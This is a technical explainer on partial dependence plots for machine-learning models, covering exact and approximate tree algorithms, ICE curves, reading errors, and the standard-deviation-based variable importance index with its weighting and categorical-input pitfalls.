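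The two methods can also average over different data. "Brute" averages over the data set the user supplies with the model. "Recursion" uses that data set only to choose the grid and always averages over the training data, because the stored shares come from there. If a bank trained a model on customers in one country and used "recursion" to compute the curve for customers in another, it would get a curve averaged over the wrong population, without any error message.

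scikit-learn's user guide, *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, says the two methods should generally be close but "will likely disagree" when inputs are correlated. It attributes this to how they treat unlikely combinations of inputs, and adds that partial dependence assumes independent inputs anyway. Only "brute" estimates the quantity that the guide defines, although this explanation makes the methods sound like equally good approximations. In the tree above, the model's predictions for the unlikely combinations are clear, but the traversal gives them the wrong weight.

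### Exact methods for trees

Liu and colleagues studied the traversal mainly through a popular version of SHAP for trees that uses the same weights. They prove that this version can give different explanations for two trees with identical predictions, and that its error can persist even with unlimited data. In simulations with two inputs whose correlation was only 0.3, the shortcut's error stayed about the same as the number of cases grew, while an exact method's error kept shrinking. The shortcut's results for the largest contributions were more than 30% off on 33 of the 96 public data sets. It was also less accurate than an exact calculation that used a random subsample of just 50 cases.

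Their own algorithm, FastPD, gives the same values as the general algorithm but avoids repeating work. It uses the fact that the partial dependence function of a tree is a sum over its leaves. Each leaf contributes the product of

- its prediction,
- 1 if the chosen value x_S meets the leaf's conditions on the studied input, and 0 if it does not,
- the share of all cases whose complementary inputs meet the leaf's other conditions.

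In the example tree, a low x₁ fits the two leaves on the left. Half of all 100 cases have a low x₂ and half have a high x₂, so the sum is 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The traversal gave the wrong result because it used the shares among only the 50 cases on the left.

These shares do not depend on the chosen value of the studied input. FastPD therefore sends the cases through the tree once and records, at each leaf, which cases would arrive there if the tree ignored its splits on a given set of inputs. It can then look up the shares for any point of any curve. The general algorithm's running time grows with the number of cases times the number of points, whereas FastPD's grows with their sum. Liu and colleagues timed both algorithms on a model of 20 trees and seven inputs, computing the partial dependence on every combination of inputs at every case. When they raised the number of cases from 1,000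 to 8,000, the general algorithm's time rose from under four minutes to almost four hours, while FastPD's rose from less than 0.2 seconds to about 1.3 seconds. FastPD's main drawback is its memory use, because the records become very large for deep trees.

Woodelf++, which Wettenstein and colleagues published in May 2026, reduces the computation further. For each leaf of a tree, it builds a logical formula that describes which inputs must take their grid values, and which must keep their original values, for a case to reach that leaf. To get a point on the partial dependence curve, the program evaluates the formulas with only the studied input at its grid value. A single run covers all the inputs because the program uses a table in which each row contains one grid value for every input.

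For a model with T trees of depth D, p inputs and L leaves per tree, the general algorithm takes time proportional to K × p × n × T × D to draw all p curves. The time for Woodelf++ is proportional to

n × T × L + K × T × L × D + T × L × 2^D × D.

The number of cases n and the number of grid values K now appear in separate terms, so a finer grid adds almost no running time when n is large. The last term grows quickly with tree depth. In tests by Wettenstein and colleagues, each extra level of splits roughly doubled the running time.

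The comparison used two large data sets and models of 100 trees with up to six levels of splits. The fraud data have 472,432 cases and 397 inputs, and the computer intrusion data have about 4.9 million cases and 127 inputs. The table gives the time to compute the curves for all inputs, or the surfaces for all pairs of inputs, without a graphics processor. The scikit-learn times for 100 grid values and for pairs are estimates from shorter runs.

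| Task | scikit-learn "brute" | FastPD | Woodelf++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud data, 5 grid values | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| Fraud data, 100 grid values | 19 hours | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| Fraud data, all pairs, 5 values per input | 35 days | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Intrusion data, 5 grid values | 72 minutes | 520 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Intrusion data, 100 grid values | 17 hours | 519 seconds | 96 seconds |
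| Intrusion data, all pairs, 5 values per input | 9 days | 568 seconds | 95 seconds |

Woodelf++ is roughly six times as fast as FastPD, perhaps partly because one program is written in R and the other in Python. Its advantage over scikit-learn is far too large to be explained this way, and it grows with the number of grid values, as expected from the formulas. The advantage can disappear on small data sets. With 353 cases and five grid values, scikit-learn's general algorithm took 0.25 seconds and Woodelf++ took 0.39.

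Friedman's shortcut is still the fastest option, taking 3.3 seconds for five grid values on the fraud data. But an exact answer now takes only about 11 seconds longer, so there is little reason to accept a curve that may be wrong, at least for trees of moderate depth.

None of these methods works for neural networks, engineering simulations or other models without trees. Liu and colleagues mention training a tree model to imitate the original and applying FastPD to the imitation, but the curve then includes any errors in the imitation. For slow simulations, engineers usually fit a surrogate model before computing any curves, because running the simulation itself often takes too long. If one run takes a minute, a single curve with 100 cases and 20 grid values takes 2,000 runs, or about 33 hours.

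## How is a partial dependence plot drawn and read?

A partial dependence plot puts the grid values on the horizontal axis and the average prediction for each on the vertical axis. In the textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, for example, the curve for temperature in a model of daily bicycle rentals rises until about 20 degrees Celsius, levels off, and drops slightly around 30. The curve's height at 20 degrees is the average prediction when every day's temperature is set to 20.

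### Choosing a display

A partial dependence plot shows a line for a numerical input and bars for a categorical one, because a line from "autumn" to "winter" would suggest values in between. Lines from tree-based models look jagged because the predictions change in steps. Greenwell's package can draw a smoothed line on top, which makes the trend easier to see but may turn a sudden jump into a gentle slope.

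For two numerical inputs, the analyst can draw the surface in three dimensions or as a flat map with colours for the heights and, optionally, contour lines. To look for an interaction, the reader compares slices through the surface at different values of the second input. If the inputs don't interact, the slices have the same shape and differ only in height.

The scikit-learn user guide shows a map of bicycle rentals by temperature and humidity. The map would show an interaction if a given rise in humidity changed the prediction by different amounts on warm and cold days. The guide reports a clear interaction because above 20 degrees mainly humidity matters, while below 20 degrees both inputs do. That pattern is not enough evidence, because a model without any interaction could produce it if its curve for temperature levels off at 20 degrees.

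If one input is numerical and the other categorical, the plot usually has a separate panel or line for each category. The textbook chapter does this for a model that predicts whether a penguin is female. For Adelie and Gentoo penguins, the predicted probability of being female falls as weight increases, but for Chinstrap penguins weight makes little difference. Each curve is an average over only the penguins of that species. A joint partial dependence function would instead set every penguin's species to the one being plotted, so the average for Gentoo would include penguins with an Adelie's bill.

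Panels can also show a third numerical input. Greenwell does this for a model of ozone pollution in Los Angeles, with a colour map of wind and temperature for each of four overlapping ranges of a pressure gradient.

### Marks on the axis

Many plots have small marks along the horizontal axis, known as a rug, to show where the data lie. The marks may stand for individual cases or for deciles, the nine values that divide the cases into ten groups of equal size. If the last decile mark is at 60 and the axis runs to 100, only a tenth of the cases lie between 60 and 100. A histogram below the plot gives the same information in more detail. Some plots also have a band around the curve. Cook, Gupton and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Dependence Functions and Shapley Values*, use one to show how much the curve varies when they refit the model to resampled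 data.

### Centring and anchoring

Subtracting a constant from the whole curve moves it up or down without changing its shape. Centring usually means subtracting the curve's mean. Friedman did this for the data on shoppers' incomes, so that each curve averages zero over the data. Anchoring means choosing a value x* of the studied input and subtracting the curve's height there:

anchored PD(x_S) = PD(x_S) − PD(x*).

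Centring turns the values 2, 4 and 6 from the three-case example into −2, 0 and 2, and anchoring at x₁ = 1 turns them into 0, 2 and 4. Neither changes the standard deviation, which is 2. The vertical axis of an anchored plot shows differences from the prediction at the anchor, x*, so a height of zero means that the prediction is the same as at the anchor, not that the input has no effect. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* places the anchor at the input's mean, which suits engineers who want to know the effect of moving away from a central design.

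### Reading the garnet plots

Friedman's plots for the model of titanium in garnets date from 2001, but such plots are still read the same way. The figure has six panels. The top row shows the curves for gallium, zirconium and manganese oxide, and the bottom row shows the surfaces for the three pairs of these variables.

The surface for gallium and zirconium shows a strong interaction. Gallium hardly matters in garnets with little zirconium but matters much more in garnets with a lot of it. The single curve for gallium, above the surface, averages over both groups, so it overstates the effect of gallium in the first and understates it in the second. The surface for manganese oxide and zirconium shows a weaker interaction.

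The models' accuracy supports this reading. Friedman also fitted a model from trees with only one split each, which cannot represent interactions. On garnets held out of the fitting, its average error was 57% of the error from predicting the same constant for every garnet. The figure fell to 43% with up to six leaves per tree, as in the plotted model. Interactions therefore helped to predict new garnets, although we can't tell from this comparison which inputs were involved.

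The interaction looks strongest where gallium and zirconium are both high, but that corner of the surface deserves less trust. Friedman mentions that many of the inputs have a long tail of high values with many outliers. If gallium and zirconium are among them, that corner is based on few garnets.

### One curve for each case

Goldstein, Kapelner, Bleich and Pitkin introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. An ICE plot shows a curve for each case, and the average of these curves is the partial dependence function. In the three-case example, the ICE curves for x₁ are the columns of the table of predictions: 2, 4, 6 for the first case, 0, 0, 0 for the second and 4, 8, 12 for the third. Their average matches only the first case's curve. The average can be flat even when some curves rise and others fall.

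The textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* gives the example of a model that predicts cervical cancer risk. The average curve rises around age 50, and so do the curves for most women. But for a few women the model predicts a high risk even at a young age, and their curves hardly change with age.

A plot with thousands of lines is hard to read, so analysts make the lines transparent or draw only a random sample of them. They usually draw the average on top in another colour.

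### Centred and derivative ICE curves

ICE curves often start at very different heights, which makes it hard to compare their shapes. A centred ICE plot therefore subtracts from each curve its own value at a chosen point x*:

f(x_S, x_C of case i) − f(x*, x_C of case i).

With x* = 1, the three curves above become 0, 2, 4 for the first case, 0, 0, 0 for the second and 0, 4, 8 for the third. They now start at the same point, so any gap between them comes from differences in how the cases respond to x₁. Goldstein and colleagues found the plots easiest to interpret with x* at the lowest or highest observed value. If x* is in the middle, all the curves meet there, and a reader could mistake this for a real crossing.

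A derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each ICE curve. In the three-case example, the slopes are 2, 0 and 4 everywhere. If the studied input has no interactions, all the slope curves coincide. Goldstein and colleagues add a panel with the standard deviation of the slopes at each value of the input, which shows where the interactions are strongest. For models whose predictions change in steps, the slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so their program smooths the curves first. The textbook chapter calls derivative plots slow to compute and rather impractical.

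### Colours and dots

ICE curves show that cases respond differently, but not which other input is responsible. Colouring the curves by a second input can help to identify it. Goldstein and colleagues use this method on a neural network that predicts tasters' scores for about 5,000 Portuguese white wines from chemical measurements. The partial dependence function rises steadily with pH, so less acidic wines get higher predicted scores on average. Colouring the ICE curves by alcohol content reveals two groups. Predictions mostly rise with pH for strong wines, but for many weak wines they fall at first and rise only at high pH.

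Each line also has a dot at the wine's actual pH. The weak wines have no dots where their lines turn upwards, so the model is extrapolating there, probably from the pattern it learned for strong wines. The average curve includes these predictions but doesn't show that they are less reliable.

### What parallel curves mean

If a model has the form g(x_S) + h(x_C), every ICE curve has the shape of g, and the curves differ only in height. Parallel curves mean that the studied input has no interactions in the model, at least for the cases and values in the plot. The other inputs may still interact with each other. For x₁ + x₂ × x₃, the curves for x₁ are parallel, but those for x₂ are not. The partial dependence plot alone can't show whether the studied input has interactions, because parallel and non-parallel curves can have the same average.

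Curves that aren't parallel show that the model contains an interaction, which may not exist in the world. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, warn that noise or overfitting can also make the curves differ. Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test for this:

1. The analyst fits a model of the form g(x_S) + h(x_C) to the data.
2. The analyst creates artificial outcomes by adding randomly drawn errors from this model to its predictions. The artificial data contain no interaction that involves the studied input.
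3. The analyst fits the original kind of model to the artificial data and draws its ICE plot.
4. After 19 rounds of this, a viewer tries to pick out the real plot from among the 19 artificial ones.

If there were no interaction, the viewer would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. Goldstein and colleagues tried the test on data from a clinical trial that compared two treatments for depression, and the real plot was easy to identify. It was much harder to identify for pH in the wine data, where they considered the evidence for an interaction only modest.

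### Log-odds and probabilities

Whether curves are parallel also depends on the scale of the vertical axis, which matters most for models that predict probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). They are 0 when p is 0.5 and positive when p is higher.

Suppose a model's log-odds are z + 2x, and the data contain three cases with z equal to −3, 0 and 3. The table shows the predictions when x goes from 0 to 1.

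| Case | Log-odds at x = 0 | Log-odds at x = 1 | Probability at x = 0 | Probability at x = 1 | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = −3 | −3 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| z = 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| z = 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The log-odds rise by 2 in every case, so on that scale the ICE curves are parallel and x has no interaction with z. On the probability scale, the rises are 0.22, 0.38 and 0.04, so x does interact with z. The third rise is small because that case's probability is already close to 1.

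The average curve can't be converted from one scale to the other either. At x = 1 the average log-odds are 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the average probability is 0.71. Someone who wants to know how many more cases to expect needs the probability scale, which gives about 21 more per 100. The log-odds scale is more useful for seeing how the inputs combine in a model of this kind.

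Software packages plot the curve on different scales. According to its user guide, scikit-learn can plot either predicted probabilities or a model's internal score. Greenwell's package uses a "centred logit" by default, according to *Introduction to pdp*. This is the logarithm of one class's probability minus the average of the logarithms for all classes. "Centred" refers to subtracting that average, not to shifting the curve. With two classes, the centred logit equals half the log-odds, so the average curve in the example would rise by 1 instead of 2.

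Other outcomes have the same problem. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 cases in which the logarithm of the outcome is a sum of two inputs and random noise. The interaction is significant in a regression for the outcome but not in one for its logarithm. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls such an interaction removable, because a change of scale eliminates it. It also warns against using a scale that is hard to understand just to remove an interaction.

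Some interactions remain under any transformation that preserves the order of outcomes. If a treatment helps men on average and harms women, no such transformation can make the two effects equal. If two uncentred ICE curves cross, or one rises while the other falls, no such transformation can make them parallel.

### Common reading errors

A common mistake is to trust the curve where there are few cases. In the bicycle model, predicted rentals fall as the wind gets stronger but stay level between 25 and 35 km/h. According to the textbook chapter, the data include few such windy days, so the model probably could not learn what happens on them. The curve doesn't show how few such days there are, since every point is an average over all the cases.

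With two inputs, marks on the axes don't show which combinations of values are common, because two values may each be common but rarely occur together. Greenwell's package can restrict the plot to the convex hull of the data, the area that a rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose. This removes empty corners of the plot, but there may still be gaps in the data inside the hull.

The height of the curve is an average prediction, though readers may mistake it for the prediction for a particular person. Padmanabhan and colleagues plot the predicted risk of heart disease against the slope of one segment of an electrocardiogram. The curve for one patient, number 22, follows the same direction as the average but lies below it at every value, so reading this patient's risk from the partial dependence plot would overestimate it. The rise between two points on the average curve also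 applies to an individual only if that person's curve is parallel to it.

Finally, side-by-side plots can have different vertical scales. Software often stretches each curve to fill its panel, so an input that changes the prediction by 0.1 can look as influential as one that changes it by 10. Friedman's captions warn about this for both the garnets and the shoppers. *Function Trees* (2024) avoids the problem by using one scale, from −63 to 63, for four panels about the same pair of inputs. One panel shows their average interaction, and the others show the interaction at three values of a third input. The average varies so little on this scale that its panel is almost a single colour. Because a shared scale hides the shape of weak effects, an analyst needs a second plot with a narrower range to study them.

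## How does the spread of the curve become a sensitivity measure?

Plots on a shared scale show which curves vary most, but comparing dozens of them by eye is slow and imprecise. The standard-deviation index summarises how much each curve varies in a single number. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018) proposed it in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* as an importance score for any machine-learning model. They reasoned that an input with a flat curve is probably unimportant, because the average prediction stays the same whatever value the input takes. They considered inputs more important when the height of their curves varied more.

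They illustrated this with house prices in Ames, Iowa. They trained a boosted tree model on 1,460 sales to predict the logarithm of the price and plotted the curves for six inputs. Predictions varied widely along the curves for overall quality, neighbourhood and living area, the three inputs ranked highest by the model's built-in importance score. The curves for pool quality, number of kitchens and low-quality floor area were nearly flat.

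### The formula

Let PD₁, PD₂, …, PD_K be the heights of the curve at the K values of the grid, and let M be their mean. For a numerical input, the index is the sample standard deviation of the heights:

I = √( [(PD₁ − M)² + (PD₂ − M)² + … + (PD_K − M)²] / (K − 1) ).

For a categorical input, it is a quarter of the range:

I = (highest PD − lowest PD) / 4.

In the three-case example, the heights are 2, 4 and 6, so the index is 2. For a categorical input, suppose a model predicts an average of 4,200 bicycle rentals a day when every day's season is set to spring, 4,600 for summer, 4,500 for autumn and 3,800 for winter. The range is 800, so the index for season is 200.

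The index has the same units as the prediction, so the season's score is 200 rentals. Expressing the predictions in thousands of rentals divides every score by 1,000 but doesn't change the ranking. Changing the units of a numerical input, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't affect the scores because it only relabels the horizontal axis.

The index is never negative, so it doesn't show the direction of the effect. A line that rises from 0 to 10 has the same score as one that falls from 10 to 0. Greenwell and colleagues saw an advantage in having to compute the curves first, since this forces the analyst to look at them as well as the scores.

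### The index for a straight line

If the curve is a straight line with slope b, its standard deviation is |b| times the standard deviation of the input. The index therefore depends on both how steeply the prediction changes and how much the input varies.

For an input spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean is 1/2 and the mean of the squares is 1/3. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is therefore 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The index is

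I = |b| / √12 ≈ 0.29 × |b|.

Greenwell and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated cases from the model

Y = 1 + 3X₁ − 5X₂ + noise,

where X₁ and X₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise is very small. The partial dependence functions are 3x₁ − 1.5 and 2.5 − 5x₂, with standard deviations of 0.87 and 1.44. X₂ is therefore 5/3, or about 1.67, times as influential as X₁.

Their preprint gives estimates of 1.48 for X₁ and 0.90 for X₂, but the two labels are swapped. The surrounding text correctly describes X₂ as more influential, by a ratio of 1.65. Both estimates are about 3% above the exact values. The choice of grid may explain this, because evenly spaced points that include both ends of the range have a slightly larger standard deviation than a continuous uniform input. With 51 such points, the scores would be 0.89 for X₁ and 1.49 for X₂.

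Greenwell and colleagues also describe the index as equivalent to the t-statistic when the inputs of a linear model are independent and uniform over the same range. The t-statistic is a coefficient divided by its standard error, and analysts often use its absolute value to rank the inputs of a linear regression. The two measures give nearly the same ranking here because all the coefficients have about the same standard error. But the t-statistic also grows with the number of cases, since more data make the standard error smaller. The index doesn't grow in this way because it measures how large an effect is in the model, whereas the t-statistic measures how clearly the data show the effect.

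The index has a practical advantage when an input appears in several terms of a regression, such as x and x². Each term has its own t-statistic, but the input has only one partial dependence function and so only one index.

### The first tests

In their main simulation, Greenwell and colleagues used a formula from Friedman's earlier work:

Y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise.

Greenwell and colleagues simulated 500 cases with ten independent inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, the last five of which had no effect on the outcome. They trained a small neural network with eight hidden units, and it explained 94% of the variance in cross-validation. They compared the index with the Garson and Olden scores, two older measures based on a neural network's connection weights.

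The index ranked the five real inputs above the five irrelevant ones. Garson's method placed the irrelevant x₈ above x₅, and Olden's placed the irrelevant x₁₀ above x₂. The test covered only one simulated data set, and its independent inputs and accurate model were favourable conditions for the index.

*Variable Importance Plots* (Greenwell and Boehmke, 2020), a later paper on their R package *vip*, gives the scores for another model fitted to 500 cases from the same formula. This model is a projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth functions of weighted sums of the inputs. The table compares its scores with the exact values, which come from averaging the formula itself.

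| Input | Exact standard deviation of the curve | Score in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| x₄ | 2.89 | 2.93 |
| x₁ | 2.17 | 2.04 |
| x₂ | 2.17 | 2.05 |
| x₃ | 1.49 | 1.38 |
| x₅ | 1.44 | 1.53 |
| x₆ to x₁₀ | 0 | 0.06 to 0.18 |

The estimates are close to the exact values, although x₃ and x₅ swap ranks because their true scores are almost equal. The irrelevant inputs don't score exactly zero because the fitted model picked up some of the noise. A standard deviation can't be negative, so these errors can only push the scores above zero and don't cancel out. The gap between 0.18 and 1.38 is wide in this example, but noisier data may make a weak input hard to tell from an irrelevant one.

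For the Ames houses, Greenwell and colleagues compared the index with the boosted tree model's built-in score, which adds up how much the splits on each input improve the fit. The same three inputs ranked highest on both measures, but neighbourhood and living area swapped places. The index is a quarter of the range of the partial dependence values for neighbourhood, which is categorical, and their standard deviation for living area, which is numerical. The swap may therefore come from the difference in formulas rather than from the model.

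They also combined the boosted trees with a random forest into a stacked ensemble, a model whose inputs are the predictions of other models. The component models have built-in importance scores, but there is no obvious way to merge these into scores for the ensemble. The index requires only predictions, so it works for the ensemble as it does for any other model. It again gave the same top three inputs.

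The last test used measurements from a NASA wind tunnel, where engineers had recorded the noise from aircraft wing sections of different sizes. Greenwell and colleagues gave an automated program 15 minutes to train and combine models that predict the sound level in decibels. The final ensemble explained about 96% of the variance in cross-validation. It had these scores:

| Input | Index, in decibels |
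|---|---|
| Frequency of the sound | 5.48 |
| Displacement thickness, a property of the airflow close to the wing | 3.34 |
| Chord length, the distance from the front to the back of the wing | 1.42 |
| Air speed | 1.12 |
| Angle of attack | 0.49 |

The scores agree with the plots, in which frequency and displacement thickness had the strongest effects, as expected, since the scores are computed from the same curves. The correct scores aren't known for either this data set or the Ames data, so these examples show that the index is easy to use but not that its rankings are right.

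Greenwell and Boehmke warn that importance scores also depend on the quality of the model. In a model that predicts badly, some inputs still rank above others even though none helps much with prediction. They recommend considering the scale of the scores as well as their order. In the wind tunnel example, a score of 5.48 decibels can be compared with a typical prediction error of 1.43 decibels.

### Rare and common values

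The formula gives each of the K grid values the same weight. If the grid consists of the distinct values in the data, a value that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a thousand times. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* lists this as a drawback of the index.

Suppose an input has ten distinct values. The curve's height is 0 at nine of them and 10 at the tenth, which occurs in one case out of 1,000. The mean of the ten heights is 1, and their squared differences from it add up to 9 × 1 + 81 = 90. Dividing by 9 and taking the square root gives an index of 3.16. If each value instead counts in proportion to its frequency, the standard deviation is 10 × √(0.001 × 0.999) = 0.32. The unweighted index is ten times as large because it gives the value found in a single case the same weight as each of the others.

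The unweighted index can also be too low. The fraud model mentioned earlier predicted a higher risk for customers who left their salary at the form's default value. Suppose this value raises the curve from 0 to 10, a fifth of all customers have it, and the data contain 1,000 distinct salaries. The unweighted index is only 0.32, because the default counts as one salary among 1,000. Weighting each salary by its frequency gives 10 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 4.

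To compute the weighted version, the analyst looks up the height of the curve at each case's own value of the input and takes the standard deviation over all n cases. This requires no further predictions if the grid contains every distinct value. Otherwise, the analyst can interpolate between grid points.

An evenly spaced grid has a similar problem. Suppose a card fraud model uses the payment amount and the customer's average payment. For both inputs, 90% of cases are spread evenly between $0 and $100 and the other 10% between $100 and $1,000. The curve for the payment amount rises steadily from 0 to 10 over the whole range. The curve for the average payment rises from 0 to 10 between $0 and $100, then stays at 10.

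| Input | Index with a fine, evenly spaced grid | Standard deviation over the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Payment amount | 2.89 | 1.73 |
| Average payment | 1.76 | 3.12 |

The evenly spaced grid ranks the payment amount first because most of the grid points lie above $100, where only the curve for the payment amount still changes. Weighting by frequency reverses the order, since most of the cases lie below $100, where the curve for the average payment is ten times as steep as the one for the payment amount.

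The better weighting depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how much an input contributes to the differences among actual customers should weight by frequency. An engineer who can choose any value in a range may prefer equal weights, since the frequencies only reflect which simulations someone happened to run. If the simulations cover the range evenly, the two weightings give about the same result.

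Vannucci places the grid at quantiles of the data and proves that, if the inputs are independent, the estimated ratio of the curve's variance to the predictions' variance approaches the correct value as the data and the grid grow. The quantiles are essential, although the proof only requires the grid to become dense. An evenly spaced grid also becomes dense, but with equal weights it would still give the wrong answer in the fraud example, however fine it was.

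A few quantiles may not be enough. In the example with ten distinct values, suppose the rare value is also the largest. A grid of eleven quantiles from the minimum to the maximum includes it as one point in eleven, and the index is still 3.02. With 101 quantiles, the index falls to about 1, which is three times the correct value.

Leaving out the extremes also changes the score. scikit-learn's default grid runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which shortens the range of a uniform input by a tenth. With this grid, the exact score for x₄ in the simulation above would be 2.64 instead of 2.89. The shorter range hardly affects a ranking if all the inputs have similar distributions, but it can matter a lot when an input has most of its effect in the extremes.

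### Categorical inputs

Dividing the range by four gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of the mean, so the range of a normal sample is often close to four standard deviations. The method comes from survey sampling, according to *Dealing with missing standard deviation and mean values in meta-analysis*. Medical researchers use methods like this when a published trial gives the lowest and highest outcomes but not the standard deviation.

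The right divisor depends on the number of values, since larger samples tend to have wider ranges. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* includes a formula by Wan and colleagues for normal data:

divisor = 2 × Φ⁻¹((n − 0.375) / (n + 0.25)),

where n is the number of values and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. This gives a divisor of about 1.2 for two values, 2.1 for four, 3.1 for ten and 4.0 for 27. Dividing by four therefore suits an input with around 27 categories but gives much too low a result for one with only a few. If the categories are equally common and there are fewer than eight of them, it always underestimates the standard deviation, whatever the shape of the curve.

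In the seasons example, a quarter of the range is 200 rentals, while the standard deviation over the days is about 311 if the four seasons have the same number of days. Using a quarter of the range to compare season with temperature would therefore underrate season by about a third.

The problem is easiest to see for an input with two values, such as whether a day is a holiday. Let d be the difference between the two heights of the curve. As a category, the input scores d/4. If a programmer codes the same input as the numbers 0 and 1, the formula for numerical inputs applies. The mean height is then halfway between the two, each height differs from it by d/2, and the index is

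√( [(d/2)² + (d/2)²] / (2 − 1) ) = d/√2 ≈ 0.71d.

The score is nearly three times as high for the same data and model. The actual standard deviation over the cases is d × √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of cases with one of the two values, which equals d/2 if both values are equally common. Neither version calculates this.

| Input whose curve changes by d in total | Score as a category | Score as a number | Standard deviation over the cases |
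|---|---|---|---|
| Two values, each in half of the cases | 0.25d | 0.71d | 0.50d |
| Two values, one of them in 1% of cases | 0.25d | 0.71d | 0.10d |
| Continuous and uniform, with a straight curve | – | 0.29d | 0.29d |

When the two-valued inputs are treated as categories, the balanced one ranks below the continuous input, even though it causes more variation in the predictions. When they are treated as numbers, even the very unbalanced one, which causes less variation than the continuous input, ranks far above it.

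These problems are avoidable because a program that computes the curve already has its height for every category, so it can calculate the standard deviation directly instead of estimating it from the range. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, defend the range by arguing that variance has no direct meaning for categories because they have no natural order. But the index measures variation in the predictions, which are numbers, not in the categories. A standard deviation doesn't depend on the order of the grid values, even for numerical inputs. An analyst can therefore use the frequency-weighted standard deviation for both types of input.

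### Other measures of spread

Greenwell and colleagues defined their measure as any measure of how flat the curve is. They worried that outliers in an input could cause abnormally large fluctuations in the curve, and suggested the median absolute deviation as a more robust choice. This is the median distance of the curve's heights from their median. Extreme heights at fewer than half of the grid values can't make this measure arbitrarily large.

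In the example with ten distinct values, the median absolute deviation is 0, so the rare value no longer distorts the score. But it is also 0 for any curve that has the same height at more than half of the grid values, so it can miss large effects. For example, a drug model might predict no effect for doses up to 60 milligrams and a dangerous one above that. With an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 100, the dose would appear to have no influence. Weighting the grid values by frequency deals with rare values without ignoring large parts of the curve.

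Greenwell and colleagues also suggested replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme predictions, when calculating the curve itself. This makes the curve less sensitive to a few unusual cases, but it is no longer a partial dependence function.

Some authors use the variance instead of the standard deviation, which keeps the ranking the same but makes the differences look larger. In the wind tunnel example, frequency scores 11 times as high as the angle of attack by the standard deviation and 126 times as high by the variance. The standard deviation is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the prediction, while the variance is more convenient for calculating shares. Vannucci divides the variance of the curve by the variance of the model's predictions. When the inputs are independent, this ratio estimates the first-order Sobol' index.

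### Earlier versions of the idea

Friedman (1991), in *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines*, had already used standard deviations to compare the parts of a model. The paper's method, MARS, builds a model from bent lines and products of those lines. Friedman grouped all the terms that use the same inputs into one function, such as a function of x₃ alone or a joint function of x₁ and x₂. He reported the standard deviation of each function as an indication of its importance and likened it to a standardised coefficient in a linear regression.

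One of the examples used the same ten-input formula as the simulation by Greenwell and colleagues, but with only 100 cases. MARS found seven functions, including a joint function of x₂ and the irrelevant x₆. This function had a much smaller standard deviation than the others, and removing it hardly changed the estimated prediction error.

If a MARS model has no joint functions, each input's function differs from its partial dependence function only by a constant, so the two have the same standard deviation over the same cases. If the model has joint functions, the standard deviations can differ. Averaging a joint function of x₁ and x₂ over x₂ usually leaves some variation with x₁, which is included in the partial dependence on x₁ but not in the separate function of x₁. Unlike MARS scores, the index can be computed from the model's predictions without its formula.

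Friedman's 2001 paper gives a related measure based on the model's slope. It squares the slope with respect to an input at every point, averages the squares, multiplies the result by the input's variance and takes the square root. For a linear model, this measure equals the standard-deviation index. For a model with many small ripples, it can be much larger than the index, because the slopes are steep even though the predictions stay within a narrow range.

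*The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (Zien, Krämer and colleagues, 2009) defines the closest precursor, FIRM, as the standard deviation of the conditional mean curve, with each value of the input weighted by how common it is. The index of Greenwell and colleagues uses the partial dependence function instead and weights every grid value equally. For an input with two values, FIRM equals d × √(p × (1 − p)), as above, except that d is now the difference between two conditional means.

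When inputs are correlated, FIRM can give a high score to an input that the model doesn't use, as in the earlier linear example. Zien and colleagues intended this because they wanted a measure that could identify important patterns even if the model did not use them directly.

FIRM was tested on artificial DNA sequences. Half of the 5,000 sequences contained the pattern GATTACA at a random position near the middle, usually with one letter changed. Because the complete pattern rarely appeared intact, a classifier trained to recognise these sequences relied on shorter pieces of it and gave the full pattern an erratic weight. FIRM still clearly identified GATTACA as the most important pattern, because sequences that contain it also contain the shorter pieces. The standard deviation of a partial dependence function would not suit this task, since it measures only the model's response to changes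 in its own inputs.

Zien and colleagues also pointed out that scores in the units of the prediction aren't comparable across models with different outputs, and they recommended dividing each score by the standard deviation of the model's predictions. The same correction works for Greenwell and colleagues' index.

Greenwell and colleagues did not cite FIRM in 2018, but Greenwell and Boehmke adopted the name in 2020. As a result, their software has an option called "firm" that does not compute the measure Zien and colleagues defined.

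### Software and recent surveys

The *vip* package in R calculates the index with the function *vi_firm*. According to R Documentation's *Variance-based variable importance*, the defaults are still those of 2018: the standard deviation for numerical inputs and a quarter of the range for categorical ones. Users can supply their own function for either type. Applying the standard deviation to categorical inputs as well makes the scores more consistent but still doesn't weight the values by frequency. The documentation includes an example with the median absolute deviation and warns that interactions can make the scores misleading.

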